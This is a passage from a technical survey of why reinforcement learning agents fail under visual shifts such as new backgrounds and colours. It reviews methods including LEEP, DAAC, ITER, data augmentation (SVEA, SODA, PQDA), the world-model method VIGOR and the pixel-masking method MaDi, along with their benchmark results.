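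The timing of an error also matters. When *DyQ-VLA* (2026) added the same offset to a robot's action at different steps, one run recovered and another failed. A success rate can hide differences between individual runs. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a slight camera rotation did not change the success rate of a household robot policy, but 8 of 80 matched episodes had different outcomes: four changed from success to failure and four from failure to success.

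Longer episodes also expose a policy to more unfamiliar images. *VOFA* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to push objects to a goal. Policies trained without varied visuals performed substantially worse on the longer tasks, where the robot passed more backgrounds and saw them from more angles.

### Acting under uncertainty

A hypothetical robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. With enough practice, it can read every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it will do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

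This example comes from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021). The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot doesn't know for certain how to read it. The paper models this uncertainty as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. In the paper's "epistemic POMDP", the hidden part is the identity of the environment. Each episode draws one environment $M$ from those consistent with the training evidence $D$, and the agent has to act without knowing which one.

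If the true environment comes from the assumed prior distribution $P(M)$, they prove that

$$J_{M^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D\big].$$

The left side is the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return at test, given the training evidence. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best one for generalisation. It usually needs memory, because the results of earlier actions are evidence about which environment the agent is in. The best policy without memory generally has to choose some actions at random.

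Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem using FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The agent guesses the label of a picture, losing a point for each wrong guess, and the episode ends when it guesses correctly. They trained the agent with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. On test pictures, the resulting policy either guessed correctly the first time or kept repeating the same wrong answer. Two variants matched its training performance but did better on the test pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

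For example, an agent might have up to 100 guesses to find the right label for a picture with two possible labels, one 80% likely and the other 20%. Always choosing the likelier label gives 20 wrong guesses on average, while trying it first and switching if it is wrong gives 0.2. The best policy without memory chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood, here two thirds and one third, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. A classifier gets only one guess, so its best choice is always the likeliest label.

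Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is unreliable, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. In a maze, for example, the agent should explore only where it is unsure of the way. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general techniques such as rewarding random behaviour can therefore perform arbitrarily badly.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured how much random action selection matters for PPO policies on new Procgen levels. The comparison used the same trained networks, which either sampled actions from their output probabilities or always took the most probable action.

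| Game | Drawn from the probabilities | Most probable action | Uniformly random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| CoinRun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| Fruitbot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |
| Bossfight | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.09 |

In Miner, a policy that played well above chance when it sampled its actions did worse than random play when it always took the most probable one. Keshari suggests that the policy may have repeated a failing course of action, but does not isolate this cause. In Fruitbot and Bossfight, the most probable action was usually the better choice, so randomness helps in some games and harms in others.

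Ghosh and colleagues' own method, LEEP, makes the amount of randomness depend on disagreement between policies:

1. Draw several sets of levels from the training levels, with repetition, so that the sets overlap but differ.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO, and penalise it for departing from the combined policy.
3. Give each action a combined probability proportional to the highest probability that any of the policies gives it.

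If one of two policies goes left with probability 0.9 and the other goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time. If both go left with probability 0.9, the combined policy does too.

With four policies and 200 training levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in Bigfish. All four are Procgen games known for large generalisation gaps. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained network, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so training several policies explains only part of the gain. However, LEEP's final policy has no memory, so it can't rule out answers that have already failed.

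The theory doesn't yet cover a change from black to purple backgrounds, because Ghosh and colleagues consider new levels from the same distribution as the training levels. To cover a visual shift, the prior must also include unseen renderers and describe how they might draw the same state. LEEP can't supply this by resampling its training levels, because if they all have black backgrounds, so does every resampled set. Its policies might still disagree on purple backgrounds, but they could also all choose the same wrong action. The task must also allow a second attempt, which is impossible if the agent has died by falling into a gap.

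### Data that depend on the policy

In the photographs of cows and camels, the link between cows and grass exists before training starts, but a reinforcement learning agent can create such links itself. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding.

In one of Suau and colleagues' mazes, the agent first sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals earns a reward. It can remember the signal, but once it always takes one path after green and another after purple, its location is enough to identify the right goal. Suau and colleagues tested it with a patch of ice that moved it from one path to the other. PPO agents improved in the icy maze early in training, then got worse as they settled into their preferred paths.

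DQN learns from a store of past experience, so its training data come from many earlier policies. With 100,000 stored steps, it kept choosing the right goal on the ice, but with 10,000 its performance declined. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones during training also prevented the decline in this maze, although random noise wasn't enough in another task. The ice changes the agent's path but doesn't alter the observations. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, also distinguishes this failure from one caused by changed observations.

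*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to background colour. An agent must reach the centre of a cross, and each of the four training environments has a different colour and starts the agent at a different end. An agent that always takes the shortest path sees each colour with only one correct action, so it can choose its action from the colour alone. If it also visits the other ends of the cross in every environment, each colour appears with all four actions and no longer predicts the right one.

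A PPO agent learned all four environments perfectly but failed when the background was white. An agent that had explored more widely generalised to white, although it had never seen that colour either. This is direct evidence, though only from a tiny world, that narrow exploration can cause failure under visual shift. The generalisation also depended on having several background colours in training, because exploring a game with only a black background never exposes the agent to another colour.

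Exploration can improve generalisation even without a neural network. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents on a five-by-five grid, storing a separate value for every action in every square. The agents always started in one corner during training and in another at test. Agents that explored by taking occasional random actions quickly learned the best route from the training corner but often did badly from the new one. Agents given a bonus for rarely tried actions reliably found the best route from both. Because the agents had no encoder, the difference must come from which squares they had learned about.

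More exploration does not always improve generalisation, because the agent also needs accurate value estimates for the extra states. Explore-Go, a method from Weltevrede and colleagues, starts each training episode with a random number of purely exploratory steps. The agent then tries to solve the task from the state it has reached, and learns only from this second part. In a four-room grid with new layouts at test time, this improved generalisation for both DQN and PPO. A method that explored throughout training covered more of the states but generalised less well, and its value estimates were less accurate.

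### What the critic needs and the policy doesn't

PPO's critic, which estimates future reward, often shares an encoder with the policy. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) shows why this can make the policy depend on the background. Two levels of the Procgen game Ninja begin with the same arrangement of objects, and in both the correct action is to move right. A trained agent takes 24 steps to complete the level with a black background and 50 to complete the one with a blue background.

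Reaching the goal earns 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening image is worth about 7.9 points in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. To predict both values, the critic has to distinguish the levels, which it can do from the background. Training the critic therefore tends to make the shared encoder preserve the background, and the policy can come to rely on it too. In supervised terms, the network has a second set of labels that does depend on the domain.

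DAAC gives the policy and the critic separate networks. The policy network also learns to predict each action's advantage, which depends less than the value does on the length of the level. An extension, IDAAC, trains the policy's encoder so that a second network can't predict which of two images came earlier in an episode.

With PPO's average Procgen score set to 100, DAAC scored 162.3 on new levels and IDAAC 163.7. PPG, an earlier method that also separates the policy and value networks but passes value information to the policy, scored 152.2. PPG scored higher than IDAAC on the training levels, 144.5 to 132.2, so better training performance doesn't explain IDAAC's advantage. DAAC and IDAAC also beat PPO and PPG on pole-balancing tasks with videos in the background.

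Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO agents trained on more levels generalised better but predicted values less accurately. This fits their account but is weak evidence for it, since training on more levels would make values harder to memorise and improve generalisation even if value accuracy and generalisation did not affect each other.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the separated encoders contain. They used mutual information $I(Z; L)$, which measures how much the latent vector $Z$ reveals about the identity of the training level $L$. Compared with a shared encoder, the policy's own encoder contained 20% less of this information and the critic's 35% more. They also prove that the expected loss of return on new levels is at most

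$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)},$$

where $Z_A$ is the policy's latent vector, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ limits the size of the returns. Reducing the information by 20% lowers this limit by about 11%. The bound assumes that new levels come from the training distribution, so it offers no guarantee for a new kind of background.

In PPO, the policy's encoder contained 37% more value information when it was separate from the critic's than when the two shared an encoder. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data. The critic influences the policy's updates, and the policy then visits states that reveal more about value. Value information can also be helpful, as in PPG, which improves when it passes this information to the policy in large, varied batches, probably because these favour knowledge that holds across levels. The risk comes from details specific to one level,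 whichever part of the training introduces them.

### Training targets that move

A supervised dataset is normally fixed during training. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify three things that change in reinforcement learning: the policy reaches new states as it improves, the true value of each state changes with the policy, and the critic learns partly from its own changing estimates of later states.

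They imitated these changes in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For the first 1,000 passes through the data, they trained it on either a growing part of the dataset or labels that were gradually corrected. They then trained it on the full, correct dataset for another 1,500 passes. Its final training accuracy was almost unaffected, but its test accuracy remained considerably lower than that of a network trained on the full dataset throughout.

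Igl and colleagues suggest that networks keep early features that are useful but not ideal. When they varied how useful the early features were for the final task, moderately useful features reduced final accuracy markedly, while nearly useless ones did little lasting damage. A network that relied on a background early in training might likewise keep doing so after better cues became available, though they did not test this.

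Their remedy, ITER, periodically trains a new network to copy the current policy, then replaces the old network with it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a new network that learned only from the old one's outputs on the training images recovered the lost test accuracy. ITER also improved PPO's average performance on new levels in six Procgen games. In Climber, it did so without improving training performance, which suggests the new network had learned better features.

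More recent work mostly studies a related problem, the loss of a network's ability to learn from new data. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes this loss to the same changes in data and targets. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the problem can also appear as poor generalisation to unseen inputs.

### Harder, easier and untested

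Acting in sequence makes a visual shift more damaging when one mistake ends the episode, or when the new appearance misleads the policy in the same way in every frame. Narrow exploration can also increase the damage, as happened with the coloured crosses. The critic's need for level-specific detail probably adds to the problem, but most of the evidence comes from Procgen, where the layout changes along with the artwork.

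Reinforcement learning can use simulators to generate unlimited new domains, which few photograph collections can match. PACS, for example, has only four. A simulator can also draw the same latent state with two different backgrounds, so researchers know that the right action is the same in both. Adding training levels can even improve performance on those levels, as it often did in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. But the new domains vary only in ways the simulator's designers included, so a program that only changes wall colours cannot show how a policy handles rain on a camera lens.

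Neither ITER nor LEEP has results on tasks where only the appearance changes, so the effects of moving targets and of uncertainty about unfamiliar renderers remain untested in that setting. KAGE-Bench could be used to test them, for example by training PPO with and without each method on a black background and comparing the results on a purple one.

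## Varying appearance during training

The most direct remedy for a visual shift is to show the agent many different appearances before the test. The small controller described earlier shows why this can work. It observes the state $s$ and an irrelevant feature $c \cdot s$, and its action is $w_1 s + w_2\,c\,s$, while the right action is $-s$. If $c$ varies between training episodes with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average cost is

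$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\Big[(1 + w_1 + \mu w_2)^2 + \sigma^2 w_2^2\Big].$$

The second term penalises any use of the irrelevant feature, and the penalty grows with the feature's variance. The variance is 1 if $c$ is equally often 1 and −1, but 0.0025 if $c$ is equally often 1 and 0.9, which makes the penalty 400 times smaller. Latent Space Perturbation has a similar effect but varies the latent vector instead of the image.

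This penalty protects against a correlation shift, because the feature no longer predicts the right action. Variation also helps with a diversity shift by widening the range of appearances seen in training until the test images fall inside or near it.

However, training must vary the right feature. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had trained on levels that varied widely, but the coin's position had never changed.

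### Random scenes and generated levels

Domain randomisation varies the settings of a simulator, such as wall colours, textures, lighting and camera positions, usually drawing new values for each episode. The agent maximises its average return over all these scenes, which is the reinforcement learning counterpart of ERM. Roboticists use domain randomisation to prepare policies for real robots, hoping that the real world will look like one more variation.

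A simulator represents each object separately, so it can recolour the floor without changing the robot, or move a lamp and redraw the shadows. Data augmentation has no access to the simulator's settings and can only alter the finished image, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*.

In KAGE-Bench, training some policies on red, green and blue backgrounds was a small example of domain randomisation. These policies performed far better on new colours than policies trained only on black, but the test changed only the colour, which training had also varied.

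Programs that generate whole levels vary the layout too. With enough training levels, CoinRun policies did almost as well on new levels as on the ones they trained on. The new levels came from the same generator, so this result doesn't show how the policies would handle artwork the generator can't produce.

### Altering the finished image

Augmentation needs no simulator settings and can create many versions of one recorded frame. The common methods make different assumptions about what may change.

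| Augmentation | What it does | What it assumes | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shift or crop | Moves the picture by a few pixels or cuts out part of it | Small changes in screen position don't matter | The right action depends on exact position |
| Colour jitter | Changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Shapes carry the needed information | Two objects differ only in colour |
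| Random convolution | Filters the image with random weights, which changes colours and textures | Outlines matter more than surface appearance | The test adds new shapes to the background |
| Overlay | Blends the image with an unrelated photograph | Important objects remain visible through clutter | Important objects are small or faint |
| Colour cutout | Covers a random rectangle with a random colour | The agent can do without any one patch | The rectangle hides the next obstacle |

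Ma and colleagues distinguish two reasons for using augmentation. The first is to get more training data from the same experience, which requires an altered image to have the same best action and value as the original. Cropping usually meets this requirement in the DeepMind Control Suite, where the robot is near the centre, but such mild changes add too little variety to prepare a policy for new scenes.

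The second reason is to imitate differences the designer expects at test time. For instance, if the background colour may change, the designer trains with random colours. These stronger changes can improve generalisation more, but choosing them requires guessing what will change at test time.

Some augmentations that are harmless in image classification are wrong for control. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but mirroring an image of a robot may reverse the direction in which the robot should move. The action in the training data would then need to be mirrored too.

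Even a suitable augmentation may leave a spurious correlation partly intact. Suppose the sky is always red when gaps are wide and blue when they are narrow. Blending each frame equally with a random photograph only halves the difference between the skies, so a policy could still learn to tell them apart. Recolouring the sky independently of its original colour would remove the clue completely.

### Why strong augmentation upsets Q-learning

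Many image-based agents learn a function $Q(o, a)$, which estimates the return after taking action $a$ on seeing image $o$. They train it towards a target that contains another estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a'),$$

where $o'$ is the next image. In supervised learning, the label "dog" stays the same however much we distort the photograph. Here, distorting $o'$ can change the target itself.

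Suppose the reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the network values the next image at 10 when it is clear but at 4 when a photograph covers it. The target for the same recorded step then switches between 9.9 and about 4. The network can only learn a value in between, which becomes part of the target for the previous step.

Noise can also push the targets upwards. If two actions are both worth 5, but random distortion independently shifts each estimate up or down by 2, the larger estimate averages 6. Q-learning uses this larger estimate, so it overestimates the value, and later updates spread the error to other states.

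DrQ reduces the noise by averaging over several slightly shifted copies of an image, which works for mild changes. RAD trains the agent on altered images without this averaging, so strong changes can affect its learning directly.

SVEA, the method that Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) introduced in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, keeps strong changes out of the target. It computes $y$ from the ordinary next image, using a slowly updated copy of the network, and trains the predictions for both versions of the current image towards it:

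$$L_{\text{SVEA}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\big(Q(o,a)-y\big)^2 + \beta\big(Q(\tau(o),a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\tau(o)$ is the strongly altered image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are normally both one half. With those weights, the loss for one step equals

$$\Big(\tfrac{Q(o,a)+Q(\tau(o),a)}{2}-y\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(Q(o,a)-Q(\tau(o),a)\Big)^2.$$

The first term makes the average prediction accurate, and the second makes the two predictions agree. The policy trains only on images without the strong changes, but it shares the encoder and so benefits from what the encoder learns.

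Hansen and Wang's earlier method, SODA, goes further and keeps strongly altered images out of the Q-learning loss altogether. It alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The agent learns its policy and Q-values from images without the strong changes.
2. The encoder receives a strongly altered image, and a small additional network uses its output to predict the representation of the original. A slowly changing copy of the encoder supplies that representation, and the loss is the squared distance between the two after both have been scaled to length 1.

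The second update teaches the encoder to ignore the augmentation without changing any Q-learning target. But the encoder can also learn to ignore useful information if the augmentation often hides it.

Hansen, Su and Wang tested these methods with random colours on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Task | RAD | DrQ | SODA, random convolution | SODA, overlay | SVEA, random convolution | SVEA, overlay |
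|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 400 | 520 | 697 | 692 | 760 | 749 |
| Standing | 644 | 770 | 930 | 893 | 942 | 933 |
| Swinging up a pole | 590 | 586 | 831 | 805 | 837 | 832 |

SODA and SVEA did much better than RAD and DrQ. SVEA's lead over SODA is small, and it is uncertain for walking because the standard deviation of SVEA's score with random convolution was 145. Overlay worked almost as well as random convolution against new colours, even though it doesn't imitate recolouring as closely.

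### Colour patches and crops in KAGE-Bench

Cherepanov and colleagues tested augmentation on eight of the hardest KAGE-Bench settings by comparing PPO trained with colour cutout to plain PPO. Colour cutout helped in seven settings, but most of the remaining gaps were large. The table shows test success rates for the six settings that did not change the background.

| Change at test | Plain PPO | PPO with colour cutout |
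|---|---|---|
| Seven moving shapes identical to the agent | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Four point lights | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Much greater brightness | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Strong light in the centre of the frame | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| All hues rotated by 180 degrees | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Red ground instead of cyan | 0.32 | 0.04 |

On the two new backgrounds, cutout improved the average return from −1,979 to −304 for noise and from −1,489 to −261 for purple.

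The largest gain in the table was for moving shapes, which resemble the coloured rectangles that cutout adds during training. Cutout hardly helped when every hue was rotated, which looks quite different from adding rectangles. It made performance worse when the ground colour changed, perhaps because the policy had learned to ignore unexpected patches of colour. Cherepanov and colleagues did not test that explanation.

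PPO with cutout also finished every training course, while plain PPO's training success rate in these settings ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. The two used different implementations, so cutout may not explain the whole improvement.

PPO with random cropping and resizing failed to learn even the training game, with a success rate of about 0.01. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also failed to learn it. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that the spatial changes these methods make to the image disrupt the screen positions a policy needs to judge gaps and time its jumps. Cropping sometimes removed the character from the image.

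The comparison between the two augmented versions of PPO supports this explanation because both use the same learning algorithm. CURL, DrQ and SVEA provide weaker evidence because they learn from stored experience, unlike PPO, and differ from it in other ways. A small shift should do less damage than resizing because it doesn't change the distance between the character and the gap.

### Changing the robot and its background separately

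Overlay changes the whole image in the same way, whereas *PQDA* (Zhou, Wu and Tan, 2026) alters the robot and the background separately. The method estimates which pixel values are usual for the background and treats pixels with unusual values as foreground. It then randomly changes the foreground's colours and replaces the background with a photograph.

PQDA also changes how the Q-network compares images. A common approach penalises the difference between $Q(o,a)$ and $Q(\tau(o),a)$, using the action $a$ from stored experience. That action may come from a much older policy, so PQDA uses the current policy's action $a'$ for the altered image:

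$$L_{\text{PAQC}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(o,a)-Q(\tau(o),a')\big)^2\Big].$$

It adds a multiple of this loss to the ordinary Q-learning loss. Zhou and colleagues give a bound on the difference between the two Q-values, based on the size of the visual change. The bound can fail when $a$ and $a'$ differ. If $\tau$ leaves the image unchanged, the bound is zero, but a bad stored action and a good current one should still have different Q-values. The bound holds if the stored action is the one the current policy would choose for the original image.

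The experimental evidence for PQDA is stronger. The table gives average returns over five control tasks. SMG is an earlier method that uses separate networks to reconstruct the foreground and background.

| Test condition | SAC | SODA | SVEA | SMG | PQDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier colour changes | 350 | 634 | 736 | 807 | 836 |
| Harder colour changes | 314 | 512 | 646 | 697 | 821 |
| Easier video backgrounds | 267 | 578 | 686 | 801 | 831 |
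| Harder video backgrounds | 116 | 271 | 426 | 749 | 754 |

PQDA's clearest advantage is under the harder colour changes. With the harder videos, it leads SMG by only five points, and it scores much lower on the running task, 185 against SMG's 303.

Most of PQDA's benefit seems to come from its augmentation. On a test that combined easier colour and video changes, the full method scored 822. Replacing only the background lowered the score to 772, and using overlay lowered it to 761. Using stored actions when comparing Q-values lowered the full method's score by only 25 points.

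The older methods may be stronger than this comparison suggests. For walking with new colours, Zhou and colleagues report SVEA scores of 705 in the easier version and 571 in the harder one, while the original SVEA experiments reported 749 with overlay. On the three tasks that appear in both studies, PQDA's average lead under the harder colours is 201 points over Zhou and colleagues' SVEA results, but about 70 points over the original ones. Differences in training or in the colour tests could explain some of the gap between the two sets of SVEA results, but it resembles the problem of weak baselines that DomainBed revealed in supervised learning.

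### Errors inside a learned world model

Some agents use a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions. TD-MPC2 encodes the current image as a latent vector, predicts the latent vectors that would follow from many possible action sequences, and takes the first action of the most promising sequence. It then repeats the process with the next image.

A new background can move the model's first latent vector away from those it was trained on. The model then uses its inaccurate prediction as the input for the next one. If each step multiplied the error by 1.5, the error would be 3.4 times as large after three steps and about 58 times after ten. TD-MPC2 normally plans three steps ahead, so its errors compound over fewer steps, but they can still change which plan scores highest.

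Park and colleagues argue that agents without world models avoid this problem because they make only a single-step prediction. This is true of errors inside an imagined plan, but such agents can still make a series of wrong moves in the real environment, as the previous section described. A planning agent can suffer from both kinds of compounding.

VIGOR, their method, adds three components to TD-MPC2. It trains only in the original scene and never sees the test distractions.

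The first component controls how many images receive strong changes. VIGOR shifts every training image by up to four pixels, then blends half of each batch in equal parts with photographs from Places, a large collection of scenes. The other half are only shifted, which gives the model a stable reference.

The second component trains the world model to make the same prediction despite the photograph. Let $h$ be the encoder, $d$ the model that predicts the next latent vector, and $\tau^w$ the small shift. For one step, the loss is

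$$L_{\text{DC}} = \Big\|d(z_t^m,a_t)-\operatorname{sg}\big(h(\tau^w(x_{t+1}))\big)\Big\|_2^2.$$

The vector $z_t^m$ comes from the mixed batch, so its image may contain a photograph, but the target always comes from a next image without one. The operator sg stops the update from changing the target to match the prediction. After the first step, the model continues from its own predictions, and VIGOR compares each one with the latent vector of the corresponding real image. Each later step counts half as much as the one before.

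The third component keeps the encoder's own outputs consistent. If $z_t^w$ is the latent vector of a shifted image and $z_t^{ws}$ that of the same image with a photograph added, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ES}} = \left\|\frac{z_t^{ws}}{\|z_t^{ws}\|_2}-\operatorname{sg}\!\left(\frac{z_t^w}{\|z_t^w\|_2}\right)\right\|_2^2.$$

This adapts SODA's loss. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would make both consistency losses zero, but it would be useless for predicting rewards. VIGOR discourages this by keeping TD-MPC2's reward and value losses.

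### VIGOR's results

Park and colleagues compared VIGOR with eight methods on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four from Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms. They trained each method ten times. The table gives the mean return and the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores.

| Method | Approach | DMControl mean | DMControl interquartile mean | Robosuite mean | Robosuite interquartile mean |
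|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | Small image shifts | 626.1 | 739.5 | 41.0 | 15.7 |
| SVEA | Strong changes with stable Q-targets | 726.2 | 815.5 | 82.8 | 38.7 |
| SRM | Random removal of image frequencies | 752.0 | 834.9 | 91.8 | 50.5 |
| SimGRL | Shifts and photograph overlays | 710.2 | 807.9 | 40.3 | 7.2 |
| TD-MPC2 | World model used for planning | 599.1 | 672.2 | 40.2 | 1.7 |
| DreamerV3 | World model that reconstructs images | 635.3 | 738.3 | 64.3 | 30.1 |
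| HRSSM | World model with bisimulation-like features | 663.1 | 749.1 | 45.1 | 6.2 |
| Dr. G | World model that compares altered images | 623.7 | 704.8 | 54.0 | 3.6 |
| VIGOR | TD-MPC2 with the three additions | 777.6 | 856.9 | 131.8 | 58.7 |

The two benchmarks have different scales. A DMControl episode lasts 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so VIGOR's mean of 777.6 is 78% of the maximum. A Robosuite episode lasts 500 steps, and its default rewards are also at most 1 per step, so on that scale 131.8 is about 26% of the maximum. VIGOR's performance is still much weaker on Robosuite, even allowing for the time an arm needs to reach an object before it can earn the full reward.

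VIGOR's Robosuite average also combines very different task scores. VIGOR scored 332.6 at putting a peg in a hole and 143.9 at opening a door, but only 35.4 at lifting a block and 15.5 at placing a nut on a peg.

VIGOR's mean score is 43.6% higher than SRM's on Robosuite and 3.4% higher on DMControl. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because Robosuite scores are low; the differences are 40 and 26 points. The interquartile means on Robosuite are closer, at 58.7 and 50.5, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. VIGOR's lead on DMControl is small but clearer, because the intervals for the means do not overlap.

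Park and colleagues removed parts of VIGOR to see which ones mattered, using two tasks from each benchmark. The table shows each reduced version's score as a share of the full method's score.

| Version | DMControl | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Without the prediction loss $L_{\text{DC}}$ | 89% | 46% |
| Without the encoder loss $L_{\text{ES}}$ | 93% | 88% |
| Without either loss | 76% | 33% |
| Shifts only | 83% | 47% |
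| Photographs on every image, no shifts | 48% | 62% |
| Shifts and photographs on every image | 62% | 79% |

On Robosuite, making predictions consistent mattered much more than making the encoder consistent, which supports the idea that errors grow within the model's predictions. The lower rows show why VIGOR leaves half its images without photographs. On DMControl, putting photographs on every image was worse than using shifts alone, and results varied greatly between runs.

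VIGOR improves DreamerV3 as well as TD-MPC2, raising DreamerV3's mean from 635.3 to 767.8 on DMControl and from 64.3 to 98.1 on Robosuite. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined sequences but doesn't search through predicted futures to choose actions at test time, so VIGOR can help even without this kind of planning.

VIGOR also learned the original tasks quickly. On Robosuite, it took 740 episodes to reach 75% of TD-MPC2's final return, while the next-fastest method took 1,365. But VIGOR needed somewhat more computing time than TD-MPC2, mainly because it had to prepare the altered images.

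### Augmentation in supervised domain generalisation

Researchers train image classifiers with many of the same changes, and strong augmentation was one reason ERM did so well in DomainBed. Augmentation is easier to use in classification because the label stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, it can disturb the value targets, and if it makes the agent act differently during training, it also changes which situations the agent sees.

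Researchers in both fields need to know which features are safe to change. In Colored MNIST, ERM trained on grey images did better than IRM or REx trained on coloured ones. Removing the colour relies on prior knowledge that colour is unreliable, which IRM and REx must infer from differences between domains. Removing colour would be a poor choice for a classifier that has to distinguish ripe fruit from unripe.

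### When the augmentation resembles the test

A pretrained image model may have already seen the supposedly new domain. Augmentation creates a similar problem when it imitates the test distraction. A policy trained with thousands of random backgrounds may handle a new video background well, but this is weak evidence that it would handle an unexpected kind of change.

Zhou and colleagues tested PQDA on a benchmark they introduced, which changes the robot's colours and the background independently, as PQDA's augmentation does. With the harder background videos, PQDA scored 725 to SMG's 599 under the easier colour changes, and 708 to 531 under the harder ones. The videos and colours were new, so the policy had to generalise to some extent, but PQDA's designers had anticipated both types of change.

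VIGOR's consistency losses clearly help, but the choice of augmentation still affects which changes the policy can handle. Park and colleagues replaced the photographs with random convolution or with SRM's frequency changes, and all three versions performed well on three tasks. They conclude that VIGOR's robustness comes from consistent latent vectors, whatever the augmentation. But in their more detailed results, the version with random convolution was competitive when colours changed and did much worse with video backgrounds. They also say they chose photographs because these better resemble natural distractions.

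Tests with anticipated changes are useful when developers know what a robot will encounter. A factory that expects new lighting should train with varied lighting and test with lamps the policy has not seen. To measure broader generalisation, researchers could leave a whole type of change out of training, such as by training with altered colours and testing on videos. They should choose all settings before looking at the test results. The camera rotations on which every method failed in Park and colleagues' study are close to such a test, because none of the methods had trained with them.

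## Masks, pretrained vision and large robot policies

Augmentation leaves irrelevant detail in the image and relies on training to make the network ignore it. Other remedies change the policy's input, either by masking parts of the image or by passing it through an encoder pretrained on far more images than the agent will see. The largest robot policies combine pretrained encoders with huge collections of demonstrations, so they also test whether scale can solve the problem.

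### Dimming irrelevant pixels

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, placed a small network called the Masker in front of an ordinary agent. For every pixel of the image $o$, the Masker outputs a number between 0 and 1. The encoder then receives

$$o \odot M(o),$$

where $M(o)$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its own number. A value of 1 leaves the pixel as it was, and a value of 0 turns it black. The Masker has three convolutional layers and adds only about 0.2% to the agent's parameters.

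The Masker learns from the critic's usual loss, without labels for irrelevant pixels, so the reward is its only training signal. If it hides pixels the critic needs, the value estimates get worse, and the next updates make those pixels visible again.

The Masker learns to hide the rest of the image because of augmentation. MaDi builds on SVEA with photograph overlays, so the critic has to output the same value for a state against many different backgrounds. This is easier if the Masker blacks out the background. Without augmentation, the background always looks the same, so hiding it would help little.

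The results fit this account. The table shows average returns on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks for policies trained in the plain scene and tested with the harder video backgrounds.

| Training images | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 175 | 183 |
| Blended with photographs | 481 | 664 |

Almost two fifths of the 183-point gain in the second row comes from one task, catching a ball in a cup. The mask made no clear difference on the walking task, where the score was 504 with it and 526 without it. With the easier videos, the mask raised the average by only 18 points, from 845 to 863.

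Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to move its camera towards a red circle on a screen, then played videos behind the circle. Near the end of these test episodes, MaDi earned 0.74 points per step and SVEA earned 0.47. Without the videos, MaDi had earned 1.95 and SVEA 1.18, so both methods kept roughly 40% of their training reward. The mask made the arm more accurate overall but didn't clearly reduce the share of performance lost to the videos.

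### When a mask hides something the policy needs

Grooten and colleagues call a pixel a distraction if the best action and its value stay the same whatever colour that pixel takes. They infer that an agent can safely hide such pixels. This holds for hiding one pixel, but not always for hiding all of them together. If a pole is several pixels wide, its position is still obvious when any one of those pixels changes. Each pixel therefore counts as a distraction, but hiding them all removes the pole. The critic's loss should stop MaDi from hiding the whole pole.

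One drawback of training a mask on the critic's loss is that the mask may learn to keep the background visible. The critic may need the background even when the policy doesn't, as in the Ninja levels that Raileanu and Fergus compared.

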